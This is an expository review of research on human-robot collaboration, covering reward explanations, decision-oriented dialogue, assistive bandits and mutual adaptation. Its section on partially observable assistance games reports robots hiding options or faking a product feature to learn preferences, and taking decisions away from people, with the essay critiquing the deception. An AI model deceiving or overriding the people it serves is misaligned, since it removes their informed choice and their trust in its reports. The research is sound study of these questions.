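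In simulated evacuations on a 25 by 25 grid, SPEAR's messages substantially raised the rewards of the simulated people, who always took the shortest path to the nearest exit they knew about. The 2021 paper also describes a robot that, while clearing a table, reached for an energy drink that was not rubbish. A second robot told it that throwing the drink away had a bad reward, and the first robot changed its plan, even though the two robots represented the table differently.

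### Reasons compared with instructions

The 2025 paper reports two online studies. In one, 12 graduate researchers in AI and robotics ranked three kinds of message (numerical coordinates, exact descriptions and SPEAR's looser descriptions) for each of five tasks. They generally preferred the looser descriptions, and 9 of the 12 would have chosen them for further tasks. In the two simplest tasks, they ranked numerical coordinates above exact descriptions. They had already seen the best solution when they ranked the messages, so they were judging what would have helped them.

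The other study measured what people did. In each of the same five tasks, 38 participants chose an action, received a message and chose again. Half received step-by-step instructions and half a description of where the good or bad rewards were.

| | Instructions | Reward descriptions | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices (out of 5) | 4.74 | 4.31 | 0.157 |
| Correct knowledge of the task (out of 5) | 1.82 | 4.11 | < 0.0001 |
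| Trust (out of 7) | 4.66 | 5.83 | 0.009 |
| Mental load (out of 7) | 2.73 | 3.56 | 0.076 |

People who received reward descriptions understood the task far better and trusted the robot more than people who received instructions. The large gap in understanding is not surprising, since the instructions left out the facts needed to answer the knowledge questions. The groups did not differ significantly in correct choices or mental load, though the instruction group did slightly better on both. With only 19 people per group, the study was too small to conclude that the methods are equally good.

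The better message therefore depends on whether the person will need to work without the robot. Tabrez and colleagues score an explanation by its effect on the current task. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead rewards a coach for how well the learner would perform alone, so the coach may hold back help that would improve the current score.

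*Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, 2023) compared reasons about the robot's plan with reasons about the environment. According to Tabrez's summary, reasons about the plan led people to comply more and decide faster, while reasons about the environment made the robot seem more trustworthy and easier to understand. Tabrez recommends giving reasons about the plan if the robot is highly competent or the person is not, and reasons about the environment in the opposite cases, which requires knowing how competent the robot is.

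### Larger tasks and mistaken beliefs

RARE's list of models doubles with each new reward, so 10 rewards need 1,024 trained policies and 20 need more than a million. The planner's states multiply in the same way, so a map with 1,600 squares and 10 rewards has about 1.6 million states. Tabrez and Hayes acknowledge in *Improving Human-Robot Interaction through Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that realistic rewards easily make RARE intractable. The Sudoku robot grouped everything into three pieces, which gives only eight possible understandings of the task. SPEAR speeds up the search for words but does not remove this problem, because it still needs an estimate of what the person knows.

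RARE also cannot represent a person's belief in a reward that does not exist. If the person in the grid walks to an empty corner because they wrongly believe it holds +200, RARE can only treat this as ignorance of the real rewards. It might tell them about the +100, but they would still head for the corner because they believe it is worth more.

In *Fix the Mind, Not the Move*, Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) address both limits with a system called SENSEI. It divides an expert's knowledge of a task into parts, such as what each object is and what each action does. For each part, a neural network compares the expert's behaviour with the learner's and predicts whether the learner misunderstands it. The number of checks therefore grows with the number of parts, not the number of combinations of parts. SENSEI then predicts what the learner believes instead, such as that the sugar is salt.

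In a study with 20 people, the researchers withheld two important instructions about a cooking game from each player. SENSEI identified and corrected 90% of these gaps, and the overlap between the players' plans and the expert's rose from 0.74 to 0.84 on their next attempt. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since everyone received the advice. Only 56% of the corrections were needed. Players reported an average of 1.90 helpful tips and 1.64 unhelpful ones per session, but rated the system 4.27 out of 5 for helpfulness.

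### If the robot is wrong

RARE and SPEAR both treat the robot's reward function as the true one, and none of their studies included a robot that gave bad advice. Reasons made people more willing to do what the robot said, so they are an improvement on bare warnings only if people can still reject bad advice.

Studies of other AI systems give mixed evidence on this. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including incorrect ones, but that people relied less on incorrect answers when the explanations were inconsistent. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change the share of incorrect advice they overrode (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them).

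Even without explanations, people in that study accepted most of the bad advice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people switched to an AI's suggestion 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. People can partly tell good advice from bad, but not well enough to protect themselves from a robot with the wrong reward function.

### If the mistake is a preference

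The person in the grid may know about the +100 and be walking left because a friend is waiting there. RARE would infer that the person doesn't know about the +100. Watching longer would not help, because both explanations predict the same path.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. For any behaviour and any reward function, some way of planning leads from the reward function to the behaviour. They argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this, because maximizing a reward function produces the same behaviour as minimizing its exact opposite, and the two explanations can be about equally simple. A robot therefore has to assume something about how people plan. RARE's assumption is reasonable for a Sudoku player who wants to win, but the robot cannot learn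 from behaviour alone whether it is true of a particular person.

A robot can sometimes notice that none of its explanations fit a person's behaviour. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) has the robot estimate β along with the weights. If β is low for every set of weights, the person probably cares about something the robot has no feature for. But someone walking straight to the +10 matches one of RARE's models perfectly, so the robot would not detect a problem this way. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can explain a person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they want.

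Separating facts from weights would avoid some of the harm. The helper may not know that the plates are heirlooms. Even after learning this fact, they may disagree with the robot about how much an heirloom should count against a late dinner, because that is a judgement. RARE's yes-or-no entries combine the fact and the weight, because the robot assumes that anyone who learns of a reward will value it as the robot does.

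*Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It allows an AI system to correct factual errors that shape people's preferences, but the system must not make those errors worse on average. SPEAR's overstatements could break this rule. If a hallway has 12 squares and two are on fire, a visitor who knows of no fires is wrong about two squares. After hearing that the whole hallway is on fire, they are wrong about ten. The overstatement may be worthwhile during an evacuation, but not if the visitor later has to go back through the hallway to find someone.

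The person's response to an explanation can also reveal a preference, provided the robot's model allows for one. RARE's model doesn't. After explaining the +100, RARE records that the person knows about it and predicts that they will turn right. Suppose the robot instead assigns a 10% probability to the person preferring the left corner and 90% to their not knowing about the +100. Someone who didn't know about it has a 10% chance of continuing left after each explanation, perhaps because they didn't hear it, while someone who prefers the left corner has a 90% chance. If the person continues left after one explanation, the two possibilities become equally likely. If they continue after a second, the probability of a preference rises to 90%, and the robot should stop repeating itself. It could find out sooner by asking why they are going left, and might also learn something new about that corner.

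## Teams in which each side knows only part of the objective

The standard assistance game assumes that the person knows the full reward function, while RARE assumes that the robot does. Often each side knows only part of it. Suppose Ana knows her weights, (0.9, 0.1), but only the robot knows that the Fast plan crosses a wet floor, which lowers the plan's value by 0.6. The robot doesn't know Ana's weights, and assigns a probability of 0.2 to them and 0.8 to Ben's.

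| Plan | Ana's estimate | Robot's estimate | True value to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | **0.9** | −0.26 | 0.3 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| Careful | 0.1 | **0.66** | 0.1 |

If Ana decides alone, she picks Fast and gets 0.3. If the robot decides alone, it picks Careful and she gets 0.1. If they pooled their knowledge, they would pick Middle, which neither picks alone, so putting the better-informed side in charge does not solve the problem.

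Here one message from either side is enough. If the robot mentions the wet floor and its cost, Ana can see that Middle is best. If Ana says she is in a hurry, the robot switches to Middle as soon as it gives her weights a probability above 3/7, or about 0.43. Even a request for Fast is enough, because at β = 5 a robot that knows Ana is unaware of the wet floor responds by raising the probability of her weights from 0.2 to 0.85. In larger tasks, each side knows far more than it could reasonably say, and the team has to work out which parts matter.

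### Talking towards a joint decision

Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*, study teams that pool their knowledge by talking. The members exchange messages in ordinary language until one proposes a decision and the others accept it. They all receive the same reward, and the team's aim is to maximize

reward of the decision − total cost of the messages

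The reward is again a weighted sum of features. The model also penalizes communication, because otherwise an assistant could share everything it knows by reading out its whole database, which would take longer than people would be willing to listen.

Lin and colleagues built three tasks of this kind and first had pairs of people play them.

| | Assignment | Planning | Mediation |
|---|---|---|---|
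| Decision | Match 8 reviewers to 8 papers | Pick three places to visit in a city | Pick a flight for each of two travellers |
| What one side knows | A sample of the scores for how well each reviewer suits each paper | The user's ten preferences | Each traveller's private appointments and the importance of every meeting |
| What the other side knows | Another sample of the same scores | The features and locations of 39 places | Both travellers' flights and work calendars |
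| Average score of human pairs | About 90% | About 90% | Close to 100% |
| Average number of messages | 18.4 | 9.0 | 10.9 |

In Planning and Mediation, the score runs from 0% for the worst possible decision to 100% for the best. Assignment is scored differently because each player sees each of the 64 scores with a probability of 0.4. On average, both players see about 10 of the scores, exactly one player sees about 31, and neither sees the other 23 or so. The researchers compare the pair's matching with the best one that the players' combined knowledge supports. They also discarded any game in which pooling their knowledge would not beat what either player could do alone by at least 25%.

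In Assignment, the software also multiplies all of one player's scores by a hidden constant between 1 and 10, and all of the other player's by a different one. This was meant to stop players from reading out numbers, so that they would say things like "Alice is much better than Bob for this paper". But it also reproduces the problem of arbitrary scales, even though both players want exactly the same thing. If one player sees 120 for a pairing and the other sees 480 for a different one, they cannot tell which is better. A score that both can see would let them compare. If it reads 50 on one screen and 200 on the other, the second player's numbers are all four times as large as they would be on the first player's scale.

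The tasks also differ in what information the players combine by talking. In Assignment, each player knows part of the reward function. In Planning, the user knows how much each feature counts, and the assistant knows only which places have which features. Mediation divides knowledge the same way, but the assistant must also add a second traveller's preferences to the first's.

### What people managed, and what GPT-3 managed

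The human pairs produced 409 dialogues of about eight minutes each. Some pairs in Assignment told each other everything they could see before deciding, which worked but took a long time. In the other tasks, people more often asked what their partner could see, or built a plan from partial proposals and backtracked when one turned out badly. Users in Planning saw a score for every proposal, with separate figures for each place, the travel time and the budget. This setup imitates someone who cannot list their preferences in advance but knows how they feel about a particular itinerary.

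Lin and colleagues then put GPT-3 in the assistant's role, with one or two human dialogues as examples. Thirteen people held 77 conversations with it. These teams scored lower than human pairs despite having longer conversations. The conversations would have been even longer if the researchers had not told people to accept the best offer they could get once the assistant began repeating itself. GPT-3 asked vague questions such as "Do you have any other preferences?" and invented flights. It ignored users who told it repeatedly that they could not fly on Friday. In Mediation, it sometimes made a proposal after consulting only one of the two travellers.

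The mix of questions, statements and proposals was much the same as in the human dialogues, so counting them would not have revealed the problem. In a more informative test, the researchers gave GPT-3 the first 50% or 75% of a human dialogue, or everything except the final proposal, and had it finish the game by talking to another copy of itself.

- In Assignment it failed however much of the human dialogue it received, because it could not calculate a good matching from the scores people had discussed.
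- In Planning it did better with more of the dialogue, but still fell well short of the human pairs when only the final proposal was missing.
- In Mediation it scored well above random proposals, and extra dialogue made no difference.

Pooling therefore requires the ability to communicate the relevant information and the separate ability to find the best decision based on it. Ordinary optimization software can find that decision once a model has extracted the numbers, and Lin and colleagues suggest giving models such tools.

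GPT-3 is several generations behind the models of late 2026, so its scores are a poor guide to what an assistant could do now. The tasks are still in use, however. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) uses Mediation to test a team of language-model agents that divide the assistant's role into planning, reasoning, acting and reflecting.

The human participants, like the scouts' commanders, acted on preferences that the researchers had given them. Lin and colleagues point out that people often form their preferences over time, and suggest that an assistant could help by drawing their attention to the choices that matter.

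### A person who is still learning what they like

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* deals with a person in that position. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and learns only from the results. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, add a robot. Each round has three steps:

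1. The person asks for one of the options, based on the results so far.
2. The robot carries out that option or a different one.
3. The person experiences the result. The robot never sees it.

Suppose Ana is trying out ways to arrange her kitchen with a robot's help. She learns how much she likes each arrangement by living with it, but the robot can learn her opinion only from what she asks for next.

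The usual measure is regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best option every time. If the person already knows what they like and only occasionally makes a mistake, the robot can carry out whatever they have asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that regret then stays finite however long the game lasts.

The same robot can do lasting harm to someone who is still learning. Suppose Ana knows that the old arrangement works half the time. A new one would work 70% of the time but fails on her first try. If she always asks for whatever has the best record, she goes back to the old arrangement and never asks for the new one again. The robot takes her repeated requests as proof that she prefers the old arrangement. To help her, it should occasionally use the new one anyway. Chan and colleagues prove that if the person most often asks for the option with the best average so far,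 a robot that keeps trying every option, but less and less often, brings the regret per round down to zero.

Their most surprising result concerns people who follow win-stay, lose-shift, which means asking for the same thing again if it worked and for something else at random if it didn't. Someone who does this alone never settles on the best option. But if results are simply good or bad, the robot can work out from each request exactly how the last round went. It can then keep the records that the person does not, and the pair can do as well as the best possible learner working alone. The robot finds out less from someone who learns well alone. After twenty good evenings with one arrangement, a sensible person asks for it again despite one bad evening, so the robot never finds out about the bad one.

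Chan and colleagues tested this in simulation with four options and 50 rounds. They trained one robot for each way the person might learn, and another that assumed the person already knew what they liked. The table shows how much the robot changed the total reward.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot with the right model | Robot that assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
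| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Asks for each option as often as it seems likely to be the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that still have a good chance of being best (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal rule (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Adding the robot raised the near-optimal learner's regret from 3.2 to about 3.9 but lowered the win-stay, lose-shift learner's regret from about 7.3 to 3.5, so the much weaker learner ended up in the slightly better team. The near-optimal learner's regret increased because of imperfect training, since a robot that simply obeyed would have kept it at 3.2.

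The robot can't fully make up for uninformative requests from the person. To pick the best of N options with an error probability of at most f, it needs requests that carry at least (1 − f)·log₂N − 1 bits of information about which option is best, or 0.8 bits for four options and a 10% error rate. Chan and colleagues simulated different ways of learning, and those whose first five requests carried more information tended to have lower regret with assistance (r = −0.82).

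Win-stay, lose-shift does well partly because a bad request does no harm when the robot can override it. The strategy is less attractive in versions of the game where the person's choices take effect. If the robot can choose each round whether to act or let the person act, it learns to try all the options first so that the person gains experience, then watch what they choose, and finally take over. The robot helps Ana discover her preferences but has no knowledge of them to contribute, so information about the reward passes only from her to the robot.

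No real people took part, which matters because the table shows that using the wrong model of how someone learns often made assistance worse than no assistance. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extends the game to people who avoid risk. The robot can see how variable each option's results are, but has to learn how much the person values each result.

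### When hiding something is the best help

A robot can also use its private information in less welcome ways. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study assistance games in which both players may see only part of the state of the world. Their game adds a set of possible observations for each player and a function, O(oᴴ, oᴿ | s′, aᴴ, aᴿ), that gives the probability of each pair of observations. As before, only the person knows θ, and both players receive the same reward.

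They ask whether a robot that shares a person's goals would ever hide information from that person. They define hiding information as taking an action that leaves the person knowing strictly less than another action would, when both have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. They find three reasons a robot might do this.

A robot can pass on a fact through its choice of which plans to offer. Suppose the crockery robot knows the floor is wet but cannot speak and can only show Ana a menu of plans. It should leave Fast off the menu. Ana then picks Middle and gets 0.5 instead of the 0.3 she would get from Fast. The robot doesn't need to know her weights, because someone with Ben's weights would choose Careful either way. But if the wet floor lowered the value of Fast by only 0.3, Fast would still be worth 0.6 to Ana, and she would lose 0.1 if it were left off. The robot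 would then have to consider both the wet floor and its uncertainty about her weights when deciding whether to offer Fast.

In the paper's example, the robot takes a list of ten software versions and removes those it knows won't work with the rest of the system. If the person knows the robot does this, they learn more from the shortened list than they would from the full one, because it shows which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot hides nothing in this broader sense. They also prove that the robot doesn't need to remove anything if it can tell the person what it knows, or if it knows nothing that the person doesn't.

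The robot may also hide information to learn what the person wants. Suppose someone is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors, and the robot needs to know whether they generally prefer machines with graphics processors. It makes one of the two look as if it has a graphics processor and watches which one they pick. This is much harder to defend than a shortened menu, since the person makes a real choice on false information so that the robot can make better choices later. It is also unnecessary once the person and the robot can talk. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking before every decision would be tiresome, but in this example a single question about the general preference would be enough.

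The remaining reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a person must choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A manual gives the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better setting, so someone who reads the summary expects that setting to be worth 4. With β = 1, that person picks the better setting 98% of the time and earns 3.93 on average. Someone who reads the manual picks it 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7 but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, and earns 3.86 on average. The difference is small and comes entirely from the noisily rational model, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The calculation leaves out the usual reason people prefer a summary, which is that a manual is long.

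Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products. Each product's value was the sum of one number that the person could see and another that only the robot might see. When the robot had no private numbers, every product it hid lowered the average reward. The more private numbers it had, the more it gained by hiding products, until the loss of the person's own information outweighed the benefit. If the person chose almost at random (β = 0.01), the robot did best by hiding four of the five products, which let it make the decision itself.

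Applying that last result outside a simulation is risky, because a low β may only mean that the robot lacks a feature the person cares about, such as Ana's handwritten notes. The robot would then take the decision away from someone who was choosing well. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they hide something and let users override it, but they tested none of this with people.

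### Agreeing on the goal but not on who does what

Two partners can want the same result and still need to find out how the other wants to share the work. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023), in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, give the example of unloading a dishwasher. The person doesn't trust the robot with glasses or china, but is happy for it to take the cutlery. The robot can lift plates most safely. A good division gives the robot the plates and cutlery, and leaves the glasses and other china to the person. The team's reward has three parts:

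R = R(task) + R(person's own actions) + R(robot's own actions)

The robot knows the task reward and its own reward term but must learn the person's. The person knows all three, so the robot knows nothing about the reward that the person doesn't.

To learn the person's part, the robot assumes noisily rational choice with an optimistic partner, who judges each action by what the team would earn if the robot responded in the best way:

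P(aᴴ | θ) ∝ exp(β · max over aᴿ of R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

If the person takes hold of a heavy tray that needs two to lift, the robot infers that they want to move it and expect help. A model that ignored the robot's response might treat the same action as a mistake. In a second version, the robot also earns a bonus for reaching situations where it could learn a lot from the person's next action.

Zhao and colleagues simulated 100 random sets of preferences in a tidying task. Robots did best with the kind of partner they expected, and the bonus for information did not significantly help. The researchers then ran a pilot in which five people each worked with four robots for three rounds. In the last round, the teams earned the following shares of the best possible reward.

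| Robot | Share of the best reward |
|---|---|
| Expects an optimistic partner, with the information bonus | 86% |
| Expects an optimistic partner, without the bonus | 72% |
| Learns one combined reward without separating its parts | 62% |
| Expects the person to teach (the pragmatic robot) | 48% |

This result is only a hint, because the study had five people and no statistical tests. The pragmatic robot's low score is still worth following up, since the pilot by Malik and colleagues did not establish whether people teach a robot unprompted.

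Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, try to learn how a person wants the whole collaboration to run. A robot arm fetches ingredients and a person assembles pizzas. Both know what should go on the pizza, but only the person knows the preferred order of ingredients and how many should be on the table at once. One set of weights covers both partners' actions:

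R(preferences) = w · (features of the robot's action + features of the person's action)

Everything the person does is evidence about what the robot should do. If they put the cheese on before the sauce, the robot should fetch the cheese first. People can also press a button to approve or disapprove of what the robot has just done. The robot treats an approved action as better than the alternatives and a disapproved action as worse.

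| | Buttons only | Person's actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the weights, simulated people | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Error in the weights, 21 real people | 1.005 | 0.911 | 0.849 |
| Share of robot actions that conflict with the preferences, real people | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

In simulation, the combination was clearly better. With real people, the type of feedback had no significant effect on the error (p = 0.07), and the person's actions alone led to slightly fewer conflicts than the combination did. The trial supports watching what people do more than it supports adding buttons. Unlike real people, the simulated people pressed a button after every robot action and never made a mistake. The real participants also made only three pizzas each, compared with ten in simulation. Candon and colleagues ran the learning afterwards on recorded data, so nobody worked with a robot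 that had learned from them.

At the dishwasher, a person might pick up every glass to keep the robot away from them, but a robot that applied the same weights to both partners could infer that it should pick up glasses too. To prevent this, the designer would have to choose features that distinguish the person picking up a glass from the robot doing so. Zhao and colleagues' method handles the glasses correctly, but it can represent only what the person wants to do themselves, not how they want the robot to do its share.

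Partners can also divide work by talking, without learning anything about each other's preferences. In *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (Groholski, Gu and Gopalan, 2026), simulated cooks keep a probability for each way of dividing the current orders. A cook speaks when its uncertainty passes a set fraction of the maximum. With two possible divisions and a threshold of 0.8, it speaks whenever the more likely one has a probability below about 76%. Talking made little difference when the cooks could see everything, but when they could not, silent teams took 58.5% longer on average than teams that talked. The study had only six runs per setting, and sending messages carried no penalty.

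### Facts, values and the cost of a wet floor

These methods all bring together knowledge that starts out divided, but few of them merge two partial accounts of the reward.

| Method | What the person contributes | What the robot contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-oriented dialogue, Assignment | Part of the reward | Part of the reward |
| Decision-oriented dialogue, Planning and Mediation | Reward | Facts |
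| Assistive bandit | Reward, as they discover it | Chances to try other options |
| Partially observable assistance game | Reward | Facts |
| Zhao and colleagues | Reward for their own share of the work | No reward knowledge that the person lacks |
| Candon and colleagues | Reward for how both partners work | No reward knowledge that the person lacks |
| Groholski and colleagues | Facts and intentions (from a simulated partner) | Facts and intentions |

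Assignment can merge reward knowledge from both sides because all the scores come from one true table, which teams outside a game rarely have. If two players disagree about a pairing, the cause must be a difference in scale or a mistake.

As with the heirloom plates, the robot's penalty of 0.6 for the wet floor mixes a fact with a judgement. If the robot reports only that the floor is wet, Ana sets the penalty herself. She might set it at 0.2, in which case Fast is worth 0.7 to her and she is right to choose it, since Fast beats Middle whenever the penalty is below 0.4. If the robot reports 0.6 as though it were a fact, or removes Fast from the menu without telling her, it has made that judgement for her. It may have good grounds, such as the owner's figure for the price of the plates, but more facts about the floor would not settle whether to use its figure or hers.

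## Yielding or persuading when the person and the robot disagree

Suppose Ana has heard about the wet floor and still asks for the Fast plan. The robot can do as she asks, refuse, or try to change her mind. If it shares her reward function, it has no reason to resist once she has the facts. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, contrast that kind of assistant with an equal partner, which has its own reward function and uses information the person may lack to guide them towards a better way of doing the task. An equal partner has to decide how long to resist before yielding.

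### Estimating how willing someone is to change

In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) study this decision with a robot arm that a person steers by joystick. The team has to clear two bottles off a table. The person heads for the one on the left, but the robot has information that the one on the right is better, perhaps because the left one is too heavy. If the person is willing to switch, the robot should keep moving right. If not, it should give way, because people who lose trust in a robot may stop using it. They call this mutual adaptation, since either the person or the robot may switch bottles.

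The robot predicts the person with a bounded-memory adaptation model. Each way of doing the task is a "mode", and here there is one mode per bottle. The model assumes that people remember only the last k steps. They use those steps to guess the robot's mode, and then either adopt it or keep their own:

P(switch to the robot's mode) = α × P(robot is following that mode | its last k moves)

The number α is the person's adaptability, from 0 (never switches) to 1 (always switches). A move straight ahead could lead to either bottle, so it puts less pressure on the person than a move to the right. In the experiment, k was 1 because most people who changed their minds were reacting to the robot's latest move.

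The robot cannot observe α or the bottle the person currently wants, so it keeps a belief over both and updates it after every joystick input. If the person keeps pushing left while the robot moves right, low values of α become more likely.

The robot also needs an incentive to take the disagreement into account. When two partners carrying a table push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move, so disagreement already delays them. With a joystick, only the robot's movements affect the task, and a robot rewarded only for the task would ignore the person. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty at each step in which the robot seems to follow a different mode from the person's.

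### One choice with numbers

In the experiment, the better bottle was worth 11 points, the other was worth 10, and each step of open disagreement subtracted 0.32 points. To simplify the robot's decision, assume that six steps remain, that the person cannot misread the robot's moves, and that giving way loses no more points. The robot starts by treating five values of α as equally likely. If the person refuses to switch, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α and rescales the results so they sum to 1.

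| | At the start | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that α = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Probability that α = 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Probability that α = 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability that α = 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability that α = 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Chance that the person switches after the next step | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Expected gain from insisting for one more step | +0.18 | −0.07 |

The first step towards the right bottle is worth taking, because a 50% chance of an extra point outweighs a loss of 0.32. After one refusal the chance halves, so the robot should give way. Insisting all the way to the bottle would earn 9.90 on average, compared with 10 for giving way.

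The answer changes near the end. With three steps left, the remaining penalty is at most 0.96, which is less than the extra point, so the robot should carry on even if it is certain that the person will never agree. Similarly, in the researchers' simulations, the robot sometimes worked out that a simulated user was stubborn only when it was already so close to its preferred bottle that it went there anyway.

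The size of the penalty therefore determines how much the person's wishes count. If it were 0.16 instead of 0.32, the total penalty for six steps of disagreement would be 0.96, and the robot would never give way. The researchers chose the number and did not derive it from measurements of trust.

### What people did

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the method with 51 people, who each worked with one of three robots for three trials. One robot always followed the person's preference, one always went to its own goal, and the third used mutual adaptation. With the third robot, 12 of 16 people switched to its bottle at least once, and 9 did so in the last trial. Only 2 of 17 switched with the robot that followed their preference.

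People rated their trust in the mutually adapting robot at 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than their trust in the robot that ignored them (p = 0.010). Trust did not differ significantly between the mutually adapting robot and the one that always followed, though a moderate loss of trust could go undetected in groups this small.

Participants first chose a bottle, and the researchers then gave the other one the higher score, which was the only thing that made it "better". A team's performance therefore measured how often it reached the bottle the robot preferred. Because participants had no evidence that this bottle was the right choice, the experiment shows that people will go along with a robot when little is at stake, but not that the robot persuaded them of anything.

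Giving way may not make people much more willing to adapt to the robot later, either. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) expected people who got their way to trust the robot more and then adapt to it more readily. An experiment with 43 people on a repeated table-carrying task did not support this. A separate experiment with 58 people suggests that adaptability is partly a stable trait, because those who did not adapt to the robot when carrying the table were also less likely to adapt when they met it in a corridor.

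### Telling people what to do

Speech had a larger effect than movement. In the online study in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), 151 people helped a robot carry a table through a door. The robot's sensors worked better if it faced the door, but the researchers designed the task so that people would prefer it to face away.

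| What the robot could do | People who adopted its strategy |
|---|---|
| Move only | 60% |
| Also say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| Also say "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

The command persuaded significantly more people to adapt than either alternative, and it left trust at about the same level as movement alone. The claim to know best did not significantly increase the number who adapted, and the researchers could not show that it preserved trust. Some participants doubted the claim, and one wondered whether the robot "was programmed to oppose me". In a follow-up, dropping "I think" from the claim raised the share who adapted to 90%, but that increase was not significant.

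Neither sentence mentioned the sensors. Some people switched before the robot had said anything, but everyone who heard the command also ended up adopting the robot's strategy, even though the command came without a reason. Most of the Sudoku players who heard warnings without reasons, however, ignored them. The difference may be that a Sudoku player could place the block anyway, while the table did not move until both partners agreed.

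People can also change course because they have learned something. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) model a person who picks the best response to the robot's action but may be wrong about the payoffs. Each time the robot acts, the person has a probability α of learning the true payoffs for that action. The robot can therefore benefit from failing on purpose early on. If it knocks a bin off the table, the person will probably move the bin next time. In an experiment with people, this model led to significantly better teamwork than models in which people either copy the robot's whole strategy or ignore it.

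The person who moves the bin has learned a missing fact, the kind RARE's explanations are meant to supply, but the person who steers to the other bottle may have given in. An estimate of how often someone switches cannot distinguish learning from giving in.

### Learning the person's weights, and adopting them

In mutual adaptation, the robot's ranking of the goals counts as the correct one. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) instead gives the person and the robot separate rewards, neither of which is the true one.

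Participants guided a simulated soldier through 40 sites that might contain gunmen. At each site a drone estimated the chance of a threat, and a recommender advised whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds, while meeting a threat without it reduced health by 5 points. Participants made the final decision, and before each mission they set a slider to show how much they valued health compared with time.

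The recommender models trust as a number t between 0 and 1. Trust rises when the recommended action turns out at least as well as the alternative, judged by the person's own weights, and falls otherwise. The recommender then predicts the person's response as follows:

P(accept) = t + (1 − t)·p

P(reject) = (1 − t)·(1 − p)

Here p is the chance, under the noisily rational model, that someone with particular weights would pick the recommended action even if they didn't trust the advice. The recommender uses these probabilities to infer the weights. It learns little when a trusting person agrees. For example, let t be 0.8, and let p be 0.9 under one set of weights and 0.2 under another. If the two sets start out equally likely, an acceptance raises the probability of the first only from 0.5 to 0.54, while a rejection lowers it to 0.11.

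Every participant worked with three recommenders, in an order balanced across participants. One kept fixed weights and assumed that the person shared them. Another learned the person's weights and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but still based its recommendations on its own weights. The third learned the person's weights and adopted them. Bhat and Shi ran the experiment twice, first with a starting estimate of people's weights based on earlier participants and then with no prior information about them.

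| | Fixed weights | Learns only | Learns and adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Informed start (30 people)** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Advice followed (out of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on it (out of 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Workload (out of 100) | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 |
| Performance (out of 100) | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Uninformed start (24 people)** | | | |
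| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Advice followed (out of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on it (out of 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Workload (out of 100) | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Performance (out of 100) | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

When the recommender started from an informed estimate of people's weights, adopting each person's own weights brought no measurable benefit. The only significant difference was that people were less willing to rely on the adaptive recommender than on the fixed one (p = 0.012). Bhat and Shi suggest that the adaptive one's changing weights made it less predictable. The participants were all students at one university, as were the people the starting estimate was based on, so an average already suited most of them.

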